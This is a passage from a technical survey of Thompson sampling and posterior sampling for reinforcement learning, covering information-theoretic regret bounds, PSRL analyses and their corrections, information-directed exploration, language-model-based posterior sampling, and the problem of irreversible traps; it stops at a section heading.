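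Besides their lower bound in terms of $H(A^*)$, Shufaro and colleagues prove that an agent that gathers little information must have high regret. Their starting point is Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of $K$ equally likely possibilities from limited evidence. Suppose that the expected rewards of any two of $K$ decisions differ by at least $\epsilon$ on average, and that the agent's history provides $I$ bits about which is best. Then

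$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \ge \frac{T\epsilon}{2}\left(1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 K}\right).$$

With 1,024 decisions and 4 bits of information, regret is at least $T\epsilon/4$.

Shufaro and colleagues choose the hardest $\epsilon$ to show that an agent limited to $R$ bits has regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT \log_2 K / R}$ under some prior. With no information, regret is linear in $T$. Their upper bound for Thompson sampling, of order $\log_2 K \sqrt{KT/R}$, is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log_2 K}$.

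An agent that also receives information from outside can learn without first making serious mistakes. Shufaro and colleagues tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions, which a small language model could answer itself or pass to a larger one for a penalty of 0.1. They chose which questions to pass on using a measure of information computed from the small model's answer probabilities. With Gemma 2B as the small model and half of the questions passed on, regret was 38, compared with 44.5 when the questions were chosen at random. With 90 per cent passed on, the figures were 26 and 27. The theory assumes that the agent's past actions do not affect whether outside information is available.

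### Twice the mistakes of the best policy

An agent can be compared with the best policy that starts from the same uncertainty, rather than with an agent that knows the truth. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that, over any fixed horizon, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes in expectation as any other policy. A mistake is a round in which the agent does not play the best arm. The theorem confirms a 2014 conjecture by Guha and Munagala, who had proved it for two arms, where no factor below 2 is possible. Sellke and Valiant credit the proof to an early version of the language model GPT-5.6.

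The arms must be independent under the prior, and each may change only when the agent plays it. Each arm's sequence of observations can be arbitrary, and the best arm can be defined by something other than mean reward. The result also holds when mistakes are discounted.

For a single round, the factor of 2 follows from a short calculation. If arm $i$ is best with probability $q_i$, Thompson sampling picks a wrong arm with probability $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. If the most likely arm is best with probability $m$, playing it is wrong with probability $1 - m$. The ratio of the first error probability to the second is at most $(1 - m^2)/(1 - m) = 1 + m$, which is below 2 unless the agent is certain.

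Later rounds complicate the comparison, because the choice of arm also determines what the agent learns. Let $L^*_n$ be the fewest expected mistakes that any policy can make in $n$ rounds, and let $U_i$ be that number if the agent first sees the next outcome of arm $i$ for free. Sellke and Valiant show that

$$L^*_{n+1} \ge \tfrac12\Big(1 - \sum_i q_i^2\Big) + \sum_i q_i U_i.$$

Thompson sampling's expected mistakes satisfy the same relation with equality, without the factor $\tfrac12$ and with its own later mistakes in place of $U_i$. Twice the right-hand side above therefore accounts for Thompson sampling's mistakes in the first round, and induction on the number of rounds accounts for the rest. The proof of the inequality uses independence. It takes two random draws of the environment and swaps the arms that the policy has not examined.

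The theorem fails badly without independence. In the problem where action 0 reveals which of 1,000 other actions is good, Thompson sampling makes about 500 mistakes on average, while an agent that starts with action 0 makes one. The theorem also counts mistakes regardless of their size, and its averages are valid only if the prior is correct. In the example with a good or bad arm 2, Thompson sampling makes 1.26 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds, compared with about 1 for the best policy, but it makes 632 on average when arm 2 is good.

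## Posterior sampling in Markov decision processes

In a bandit, Thompson sampling draws a new hypothesis for every action. In a Markov decision process, the best response to a hypothesis is a policy, which takes multiple steps to carry out. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) therefore keeps each hypothesis for a whole episode. Suppose there are $L$ episodes of $\tau$ steps each, for a total of $T = L\tau$ steps, and every episode starts in the same state.

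1. Draw a decision process $\hat\theta_\ell$ from the posterior.
2. Compute a policy $\hat\pi_\ell$ that is optimal for $\hat\theta_\ell$.
3. Follow $\hat\pi_\ell$ to the end of the episode, then update the posterior on the transitions and rewards observed.

Strens proposed the method in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) gave it its present name and proved its first regret bound in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*.

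With finitely many states, the update can be as simple as in the Bernoulli bandit. For each state and action, the agent can describe its belief about the probabilities of the next states by a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The distribution has one count per possible next state, and after each transition the agent adds 1 to the count of the state it reached. The sampled process is fully known, so the agent can plan for it with ordinary dynamic programming.

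### Why the agent samples once per episode

Suppose an agent starts each episode in the middle of a corridor, twenty steps from either end. A reward of 1 lies at one end, and the agent's prior gives each end probability 1/2. An episode lasts twenty steps, and the agent learns nothing until it reaches an end.

PSRL draws one of the two hypotheses and walks straight to the corresponding end. One episode reveals where the reward is, so the total expected regret is 1/2. An agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would move left or right at random. It would reach an end only if all twenty draws in an episode agreed, which has probability 1/524,288. Until then, it would miss the whole reward in every episode.

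Information in a decision process may lie many steps away, and an agent can reach it only by acting consistently. PSRL does this by following the policy for one sampled hypothesis throughout each episode, so it cannot react to what it learns along the way. It keeps following that policy even if the first few steps refute the hypothesis.

### Regret as a prediction error

Let $V_\theta^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ from the initial state under hypothesis $\theta$. If $\theta$ is true and $\pi^*$ is its optimal policy, the regret of episode $\ell$ is $V_\theta^{\pi^*} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi_\ell}$. This difference is awkward to analyse because the agent never observes $\pi^*$.

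Osband and colleagues remove $\pi^*$ with the matching property of Thompson sampling. Given the history, $\theta$ and $\hat\theta_\ell$ have the same distribution. The best achievable value depends only on the decision process, so it has the same expectation for both, $\mathbb{E}_\ell[V_\theta^{\pi^*}] = \mathbb{E}_\ell[V_{\hat\theta_\ell}^{\hat\pi_\ell}]$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\ell\big[V_\theta^{\pi^*} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi_\ell}\big] = \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[V_{\hat\theta_\ell}^{\hat\pi_\ell} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi_\ell}\big].$$

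The right-hand side compares the value of one policy under two processes, the sampled one and the true one. The agent can compute the first value, and the episode provides evidence about the second. Expected regret is how much the first exceeds the second on average. In the corridor, the policy's value under the sampled process is always 1, but the first episode earns 1/2 on average, so the expected regret is 1/2.

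A prediction error over a whole episode is a sum of errors at single steps. Write $\hat r$, $\hat P$ and $\hat V_h$ for the rewards, transition probabilities and values from step $h$ onwards under the sampled process, and $r$, $P$ and $V_h$ for the same quantities under the true one, all for the policy $\hat\pi_\ell$. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\hat V_h(s) - V_h(s) = (\hat r - r)(s,a) + \sum_{s'} (\hat P - P)(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s') + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(\hat V_{h+1} - V_{h+1}\big)(s').$$

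The last sum is the same difference one step later, averaged over the states that the agent really reaches. Applying the equation again at each later step gives

$$V_{\hat\theta_\ell}^{\hat\pi_\ell} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi_\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{\tau} \Big((\hat r - r)(s_h, a_h) + \sum_{s'} (\hat P - P)(s' \mid s_h, a_h)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big)\right],$$

where the expectation is over trajectories in the true process. Errors therefore matter only for states and actions that the agent visits, and each visit provides data that reduces them.

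With $S$ states and $A$ actions, suppose that the agent has taken an action $N$ times in some state. The true transition probabilities then probably differ from the observed frequencies by a total of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, up to logarithms. The same holds for the sampled probabilities, since they have the same posterior distribution. Future values are at most $\tau$, so the visit adds an error of order $\tau\sqrt{S/N}$. Summing $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all visits to the $SA$ pairs gives at most order $\sqrt{SAT}$, and therefore

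$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) = O\big(\tau S \sqrt{A\,T \ln(SAT)}\big).$$

The theorem holds for any prior if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the transition rule is the same at every step of an episode.

### Experiments against UCRL2

Most earlier algorithms with regret guarantees relied on optimism. UCRL2, for example, plans for the most favourable decision process that is still statistically plausible. Osband and colleagues compared UCRL2 with PSRL on RiverSwim and on random decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. RiverSwim is a chain of six states. Swimming left always succeeds and leads to a small reward at the left end, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger reward at the right end. The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations per environment.

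| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes, episodes of 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random processes, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |
| RiverSwim, episodes of 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |

UCRL2 had between 6 and 34 times as much regret as PSRL. The random processes favoured PSRL because they were drawn from its prior, but its relative advantage was larger on RiverSwim, which was not. Osband and colleagues attribute the weakness of UCRL2 to its separate confidence bounds for each state and action, which allow for the very unlikely case that all of them have the worst possible error at once.

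The regret bound explains little of this performance. With the constant from the proof, the bound for a problem of RiverSwim's size is about 318,000 after 10,000 steps, although regret cannot exceed the number of steps. The bound falls below that limit only after about 16 million steps. UCRL2 has a bound of nearly the same form, so the bounds don't predict which algorithm will do better.

### The information ratio of an episode

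The entropy bound applies directly if we treat every policy as an arm of a bandit. With six states, two actions and twenty steps, however, there are $2^{120}$ policies, so bounding the information ratio by half the number of arms would be useless. A useful bound must account for the fact that policies share transitions, so an episode under one policy is informative about many others.

Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a limit. They assume that rewards are known and that each step $h$ of an episode has its own unknown transition rule $P_h$. The prior treats the rules for different steps as independent. A hypothesis $\theta$ is then a list of $\tau$ transition rules, and an episode takes the place of a round:

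$$r_\ell = \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[V_\theta^{\pi^*} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi_\ell}\big], \qquad g_\ell = I_\ell\big(\theta;\, \text{trajectory of episode } \ell\big), \qquad \Gamma_\ell = \frac{r_\ell^2}{g_\ell},$$

where the information is conditional on the policy.

The proof uses the mean model $\bar\theta$, whose transition probabilities $\bar P_h$ are the posterior averages. Because the steps are independent, the expected value of a fixed policy equals its value in the mean model. The sampled policy $\hat\pi_\ell$ is independent of $\theta$ given the history and has the same distribution as $\pi^*$, so $\mathbb{E}_\ell[V_\theta^{\hat\pi_\ell}] = \mathbb{E}_\ell[V_{\bar\theta}^{\hat\pi_\ell}] = \mathbb{E}_\ell[V_{\bar\theta}^{\pi^*}]$ and

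$$r_\ell = \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[V_\theta^{\pi^*} - V_{\bar\theta}^{\pi^*}\big].$$

This again compares one policy under two processes, so it splits into errors at single steps, this time along trajectories in the mean model. Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi^*$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ of the mean model. Let $\delta_h(s,a)$ be the error in the expected future value after that step:

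$$\delta_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(P_h - \bar P_h\big)(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s'),$$

where $V_{h+1}$ is the value of $\pi^*$ under the truth from the next step onwards. Then

$$r_\ell = \sum_{h,s,a} \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[d_h(s,a)\, \delta_h(s,a)\big].$$

The agent knows neither factor, and the two are correlated, because $\pi^*$ tends to visit the places where the true future value is higher than the agent expects. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates them. With $\bar d_h = \mathbb{E}_\ell[d_h]$,

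$$r_\ell^2 \le \left(\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\ell[d_h(s,a)^2]}{\bar d_h(s,a)}\right) \left(\sum_{h,s,a} \bar d_h(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[\delta_h(s,a)^2\big]\right).$$

A probability is never smaller than its square, so each term in the left bracket is at most 1 and the bracket is at most $SA\tau$. For the right bracket, Pinsker's inequality gives $\delta_h^2 \le \tfrac{\tau^2}{2} D(P_h \,\|\, \bar P_h)$, since future values lie between 0 and $\tau$.

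It remains to recognise the divergences as information. By the chain rule, the information in a trajectory is the sum of what each transition adds. Earlier steps of the same episode do not change the agent's prediction for step $h$, because the rules for different steps are independent. The agent therefore predicts with $\bar P_h$ throughout the episode. The sampled policy also has the same distribution as $\pi^*$, so $\bar d_h$ is the probability that PSRL itself visits $s$ and takes $a$. Hence

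$$g_\ell = \sum_{h,s,a} \bar d_h(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}_\ell\Big[D\big(P_h(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

and combining the three steps gives $\Gamma_\ell \le \tfrac12 SA\tau^3$. Hao and Lattimore state the limit as $2SA\tau^3$, because they separately bound a part of the regret that is in fact zero.

Summing over episodes as in the bandit proof gives

$$\mathrm{BayesReg} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 SA\tau^3 \cdot I(\theta; \text{data}) \cdot L}.$$

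Transition probabilities are continuous, so the entropy of $\theta$ is generally infinite, but $L$ episodes can provide only finite information about it. There are $SA\tau$ combinations of state, action and step, each with $S - 1$ unknown probabilities. Hao and Lattimore prove that the total information is at most $2S^2A\tau \ln(SL\tau)$, so regret is of order $S^{3/2} A\, \tau^2 \sqrt{L}$, up to logarithmic factors.

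Prior knowledge can greatly lower this bound. With 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 20 steps, the general limit on the information after 10,000 episodes is about 290,000 nats. If the agent knows that each step follows one of two candidate transition rules, the limit is $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats. The regret bound then drops below the trivial limit of $\tau L$ after about 6,900 episodes, compared with more than ten million without that knowledge.

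### The compressed environment

An agent can choose well without knowing every transition probability. For each state, action and step, it needs only the expected future value, which is one number instead of $S - 1$. Hao and Lattimore exploit this with the compression that Dong and Van Roy had used for bandits. They divide the hypotheses into cells such that

$$V_{\theta}^{\pi^*_{\theta}} - V_{\theta'}^{\pi^*_{\theta}} \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta' \text{ in the same cell},$$

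and the learning target is the cell $\zeta$ that contains the truth.

One can build such cells backwards from the last step, where only the known rewards matter. At each earlier step, the cells for later steps approximately fix the future values, and rounding the expected future value of each state and action defines the cells for the current step. This takes $SA\tau$ rounded numbers, so the entropy of $\zeta$ is of order $SA\tau \ln(\tau/\epsilon)$ nats, smaller than before by a factor of about $S$.

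Hao and Lattimore's proof that the agent can learn about the cell instead of the whole model contained an error. They chose representatives for each cell with a lemma that applies only to finitely many hypotheses, while a cell of transition models is a continuum. Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, found the error and corrected it. They represent each cell by its posterior mean,

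$$\tilde\theta_\ell = \mathbb{E}_\ell[\theta \mid \zeta].$$

If the steps remain independent within each cell, as they do when one builds the cells backwards, a fixed policy has the same expected value under $\tilde\theta_\ell$ as under $\theta$. Replacing $\theta$ by $\tilde\theta_\ell$ therefore leaves the expected value of the sampled policy unchanged. The replacement lowers the expected value of $\pi^*$ by at most $\epsilon$, because $\pi^*$ loses at most $\epsilon$ under any hypothesis in the cell. The episode's regret is therefore at most $\epsilon$ plus the regret in the compressed environment.

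The earlier proof now applies with $\tilde\theta_\ell$ in place of $\theta$. The representative depends on the truth only through the cell $\zeta$, so the information gains add up to at most $H(\zeta)$. The result is

$$\mathrm{BayesReg} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 SA\tau^3\, H(\zeta)\, L} + \epsilon L,$$

and setting $\epsilon = 1/L$ gives order $SA\tau^2\sqrt{L}$.

Moradipari and colleagues also found counterexamples to a step in Hao and Lattimore's extension to linear decision processes, where transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Hao and Lattimore had claimed a bound that depends on $d$ but not on the number of states. But the unknown weights on the features can vary with the next state, so there may be many more than $d$ unknowns. For a finite number of states $S$, the corrected bound includes a factor of $\sqrt{dS}$.

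### Removing the factor for states and actions

The bound on the ratio contains a factor of $SA$ because the proof allows for an agent that does not know which states and actions the optimal policy visits. Once the agent has learned this, $d_h$ hardly varies under the posterior, and $\mathbb{E}_\ell[d_h^2]/\bar d_h$ is close to $d_h$. The visit probabilities at each step add up to 1, so the left bracket in the Cauchy-Schwarz step falls from $SA\tau$ towards $\tau$.

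Moradipari and colleagues make this precise. They also replace the largest possible future value by the value diameter $\lambda$. For a given environment, this is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states at the same step, plus the largest range of a single reward, and $\lambda$ is an average of it over the prior. It is at most $\tau + 1$, and can be much smaller if the agent can get from any state to any other quickly. Their bound is of order

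$$\lambda\, \tau \sqrt{SAL} + T_0.$$

The constant $T_0$ covers the time until the posterior concentrates. It depends on the prior, and Moradipari and colleagues warn that it may dominate in practice.

Their assumptions are also restrictive. PSRL must eventually collect enough data to identify the true environment, and it won't if it settles on a policy that avoids the places where two hypotheses differ. Almost every optimal policy must also have a positive probability of visiting every state and taking every action there. A deterministic policy violates this condition because it takes only one action in each state. The example Moradipari and colleagues give restricts the agent to $\epsilon$-greedy policies.

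### How the bounds compare

The table omits constants and logarithms. Its last column shows the number of episodes after which each bound falls below the trivial limit of $\tau L$, for 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps.

| Analysis of PSRL | Main assumptions | Bayesian regret | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | any prior; same rules at every step | $S\sqrt{A\tau^3L}$ | 10,000 |
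| Lu and Van Roy (2019) | particular Dirichlet prior, further conditions | $\sqrt{SA\tau^3L}$ | 1,000 |
| Hao and Lattimore, whole model | independent steps; known rewards | $\sqrt{S^3A^2\tau^4L}$ | 10,000,000 |
| Hao and Lattimore, compressed, with the corrected proof | independent steps; known rewards | $\sqrt{S^2A^2\tau^4L}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Moradipari and colleagues | independent steps; the true environment becomes known; optimal policies visit everything | $\lambda\tau\sqrt{SAL} + T_0$ | 20,000 if $\lambda = \tau$ and $T_0 = 0$ |

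The table's entry for Lu and Van Roy's *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* follows the summary by Moradipari and colleagues. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Gouverneur and colleagues, 2022) uses relative entropy and the Wasserstein distance to bound the lowest Bayesian regret that any agent can achieve, and applies the bounds to bandits and to online optimisation with partial feedback. Its result therefore has no direct counterpart in the table.

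The 2013 analysis covers an easier problem, since data from one step of an episode also apply to the others. Repeating its argument with separate visit counts for each step increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt\tau$, and the last column becomes 200,000. The resulting regret bound is still smaller than the compressed bound by a factor of $\sqrt{A}$. So for general priors, the entropy argument has not produced the best bounds for PSRL. Its advantages are that it can use an informative prior and applies to other policies.

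### Minimax regret under any prior

For processes with different rules at each step, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{SA\tau^3L}$ on the hardest problems once $L$ is large. In September 2026, Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unmodified PSRL matches this rate under every prior. Up to logarithms, their bound is of order

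$$\sqrt{SA\tau^3L} + S^2A\tau^2.$$

The prior may correlate rewards and transitions across all states, actions and steps, which the analyses based on the information ratio do not allow.

They return to the prediction error $(\hat P - P)\hat V$. The difficulty is that the sampled transition rule $\hat P$ and the sampled future value $\hat V$ come from the same random draw, so their errors are correlated. A bound that holds for every possible $\hat V$ costs an extra factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Let $P^{\mathrm{e}}$ be the observed frequencies of the next states and $V$ the optimal future value under the truth. Goo and Hong write

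$$(\hat P - P)\hat V = (\hat P - P^{\mathrm{e}})\hat V + (P^{\mathrm{e}} - P)V + (P^{\mathrm{e}} - P)(\hat V - V).$$

The value function in $(P^{\mathrm{e}} - P)V$ is fixed once the true process is fixed, so the error is that of estimating a single average and has no factor of $\sqrt S$. The same bound holds for $(\hat P - P^{\mathrm{e}})\hat V$, because the sampled process has the same posterior distribution as the true one. Only the last product needs the larger bound, which includes the factor of $\sqrt S$, and this product contains the difference $\hat V - V$, which shrinks as the agent learns. Goo and Hong show that the errors already counted in the regret control the variance of this difference, so the main term does not include the extra $\sqrt S$.

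In the example with 10 states, the additive term $S^2A\tau^2$ exceeds the main term until about 100,000 episodes. With this term included, the bound improves on the trivial limit after about 14,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Goo and Hong also explain why the information ratio had not given this result. The usual analysis bounds the ratio and the entropy separately, each by its worst case over priors. But the prior with the highest ratio may not have the highest entropy, and they construct an example in which combining the two worst cases loosens the bound by a polynomial factor. They omit Hao and Lattimore's compressed bound from their list of established results because of the error in its proof.

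Goo and Hong's bound is still on Bayesian regret. Belomestny and colleagues list modified algorithms that combine posterior sampling with optimism and have tight worst-case bounds.

Other recent work changes what the agent samples. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) use an agent that keeps a normal distribution for the long-run value of each action in each state and samples from it, without a transition model. The regret is of order $\tau^2\sqrt{SAT}$, a factor of $\tau$ above the lower bound. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret when the state space is unbounded.

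### Information-directed reinforcement learning

In decision processes, information-directed sampling chooses a randomised policy that minimises $\Gamma_\ell$. Its ratio is at most that of PSRL, so the limit of $\tfrac12 SA\tau^3$ and the resulting regret bound also apply to it. A mixture of two policies still achieves the minimum, but the agent would have to search over all policies to find them. Hao and Lattimore note that the computation might grow exponentially with $S$ and $\tau$.

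They avoid the search by maximising a sum instead of minimising a ratio:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[V_\theta^{\pi}\big] + w\, I_\ell\big(\theta;\, \text{trajectory under } \pi\big).$$

The information in a trajectory is a sum over steps, so the agent can treat it as additional reward. The best policy is the optimal one for the mean model with rewards

$$r'_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + w\, \mathbb{E}_\ell\Big[D\big(P_h(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

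and ordinary dynamic programming finds it. The bonus is large where plausible models disagree about the next state, and the agent can estimate it from posterior samples. With a suitable weight $w$, the rule has the same regret bound as the original one, up to a constant.

The theoretical weight is very large. For tabular problems, Hao and Lattimore's choice amounts to $w = \tau\sqrt{L/(S\ln(SL\tau))}$. With 6 states, 20 steps and 1,000 episodes, this is about 75 units of reward per nat, although an episode can yield at most 20 units. An agent with this weight would spend its early episodes almost entirely on exploration. The weight is this large because the limits on the ratio and the information are loose, so a practitioner would probably tune it instead.

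Unlike PSRL, this rule can assign value to a test that no optimal policy would include. But its bonus counts information about the whole transition model, including parts that don't affect the best policy. Hao and Lattimore's compressed version would avoid that, but finding the compressed environment requires a grid search that they concede is inefficient.

### Learning without episodes

Many systems run continuously and never return to a starting state, so the agent must decide when to draw a new hypothesis. In their experiments without resets, Osband and colleagues used a rule from UCRL2, which starts a new episode whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Under this rule, the agent changes its policy often at first and rarely later, when new data hardly alter the posterior.

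In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues (2017) studied a version of this method in which the agent also draws a new hypothesis when the current episode exceeds a length limit that grows slowly from one episode to the next. They proved that its Bayesian regret is at most of order $BS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, where $B$ is an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect an optimal agent's total reward in the long run.

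The bound requires the process to be weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake, and $B$ limits how much reward it loses in doing so.

UCRL2's bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ shows the same dependence. The diameter $D$ is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each attempt to leave one of the states succeeds with probability one in a million. Then $D$ is a million, and even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is uninformative until about $8 \times 10^{12}$ steps. If leaving is impossible, $D$ is infinite and the bound is always uninformative. In the episodic setting, resets play the same role as a finite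 diameter, because they limit the loss from any mistake to at most $\tau$.

### Approximate posteriors and language models

All these bounds for PSRL assume that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and finds the optimal policy for the sampled MDP. Both steps are feasible with a Dirichlet prior and a few thousand states, but neither is feasible when the states are images or the transition model is a neural network.

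Hao and Lattimore mention several ways to approximate posterior samples for neural networks. One can train an ensemble of networks and pick one at random, switch off random units of a single network (dropout), or add noise to a single network's training so that its parameters vary over plausible values. These methods restrict what the agent can explore. For example, an ensemble of ten networks offers at most ten policies at a time, and if none of them visits an important state, the agent may never gather the data needed to correct the networks.

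Moradipari and colleagues report that Sasso, Conserva and Rauber applied a deep-learning version of posterior sampling to Atari video games in 2023. This version significantly outperformed earlier methods based on randomised value functions and was competitive with a leading method that learns a model of the game.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to carry out the steps of PSRL. One model updates a written description of the agent's beliefs after each episode, another draws a plausible hypothesis from that description, and a third chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. In natural-language tasks that required careful exploration, this agent did considerably better than earlier designs that left exploration to the language model. The prior can be ordinary text, so background knowledge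 is easy to supply. But nothing guarantees that the written beliefs follow Bayes' rule or that the sampled hypotheses match those beliefs, and the proofs about PSRL rely on the sampled and true processes having the same distribution.

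## Irreversible mistakes and what a safe fallback must provide

The regret bounds for decision processes assume either that the environment resets or that the agent can get back from any state it enters. Either condition limits the damage a mistake can do, but many real tasks have no such limit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

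### A trap that no algorithm can reliably avoid

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent starts in state $s_1$ and has two actions. In environment 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in $s_1$, while action $b$ takes it to state $s_2$, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. Environment 2 swaps $a$ and $b$. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

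State $s_2$ is a trap, a state that destroys long-run value for good. To make this precise, Kosoy defines the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^0(s,a) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\, (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted total into an average reward. An action leads into a trap if its long-run value is lower than that of the best action in the same state. A permanent loss of 0.1 per round therefore counts as a trap, whereas losing a million rounds of reward and then recovering does not, because the temporary loss's share of the average vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An irreversible action is harmless if the rewards available afterward are just as good.

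Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. Let $q$ be the probability that the algorithm takes $a$ in the first round. It has observed nothing yet, so $q$ is the same in both environments. An agent that starts with the wrong action earns 0 in all $T$ rounds, and the optimal policy earns $T$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T \mid 1) \ge (1-q)\,T, \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(T \mid 2) \ge q\,T.$$

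The two lower bounds add up to $T$, so at least one of them is at least $T/2$. Tossing a fair coin gives regret of exactly $T/2$ in both environments, because the agent learns from the first reward which environment it is in. Thompson sampling with even prior odds is equivalent to this coin toss, so its regret is linear, but no algorithm has lower worst-case regret.

### The entropy bound with a trap

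To apply the entropy argument, one must decide which round to charge for the loss. Kosoy proves that an agent's regret is the discounted sum of the value that each of its actions gives up, compared with the best action in the same state. The same accounting without discounting charges the whole cost of a trap to the round in which the agent enters it. The ratio for the example is not in Kosoy's paper, but it follows directly. With even odds, Thompson sampling loses $T$ with probability 1/2 and always learns which environment it is in:

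$$r_1 = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad g_1 = \ln 2, \qquad \Gamma_1 = \frac{T^2}{4 \ln 2}.$$

For 1,000 rounds the ratio is about 361,000. If the wrong action cost one unit of reward and had no further effect, the ratio would be 0.36, with the same entropy and the same information gain. (Charging each round for the reward missing in that round is no better. An agent in the trap loses 1 per round and learns nothing, so its ratio is infinite.)

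All the regret arises in one round, and the entropy argument gives

$$\frac{T}{2} \le \sqrt{\Gamma_1\, H(A^*)} = \sqrt{\frac{T^2}{4\ln 2}\cdot \ln 2} = \frac{T}{2}.$$

The inequality is true but uninformative, because the ratio already contains the regret that the inequality is supposed to bound. Using $\Gamma_1$ as the limit for all $T$ rounds would give a regret bound of $T^{3/2}/2$, which is more than the agent could lose.

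The bounds on the information ratio in bandits assume that rewards lie in an interval of length 1. If the interval has length $B$, the bound for $K$ actions becomes $B^2K/2$ and the regret bound becomes $B\sqrt{\tfrac12 K H(A^*)\, T}$. The regret bound still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ if $B$ is fixed, but $B$ is not fixed in a trap, where the loss from a single action is as large as the remaining horizon.

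Low entropy does not help either. If the agent gives environment 2 a probability of only 0.001, Thompson sampling enters the trap with probability $2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, and its expected regret over a million rounds is about 2,000. In an ordinary two-armed bandit with the same entropy of 0.0079 nats, the bound is 89. Always taking action $a$ would halve the regret to 1,000, but it would still be linear in $T$. A low regret bound requires a small possible loss in each round as well as low uncertainty.

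Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, found a similar difference between predicting and acting. A predictor that initially gives more weight to simpler sources makes few more errors than one that knows the true source, and the excess depends only on the source's complexity and the number of unavoidable errors. For an agent whose actions affect its environment, Hutter concluded that complexity alone cannot give a useful bound on reward.

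A single action can even have infinite expected regret. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input $x$ in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The policy works well near $x = 0$, which represents familiar inputs. Suppose committing gives a reward of $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$ for some constant $L > 0$, and inputs are so spread out that their average distance from 0 is infinite. Then any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

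### How episodic regret hides the problem

Redefining regret can make it sublinear despite traps. Kosoy describes an episodic measure that needs no resets. For each episode, it compares the agent with a policy that repeats the agent's behaviour in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. If the agent has already entered a trap, the comparison policy starts the episode in the trap too.

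Suppose the agent in the example acts for 100 episodes of 100 steps each, without resets. Thompson sampling enters the trap in the first episode with probability 1/2, so its expected regret in that episode is 50. Its regret in later episodes is zero by this measure, because no policy can earn reward from inside the trap. Total expected regret is therefore 50, while the expected loss of reward is 5,000. If the environment reset after every episode, 50 would be the correct expected loss.

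An algorithm can therefore have sublinear episodic regret and still make a mistake it can't recover from. According to Kosoy, algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Plaut and colleagues, who call Kosoy's example the "Heaven or Hell" problem, object to measures like episodic regret for the same reason. They group these measures with resets and communicating processes, because all of them in effect assume that the agent can make up for any error. The other assumptions they list are prior knowledge of what is safe and outside help.

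### Thompson sampling in general environments

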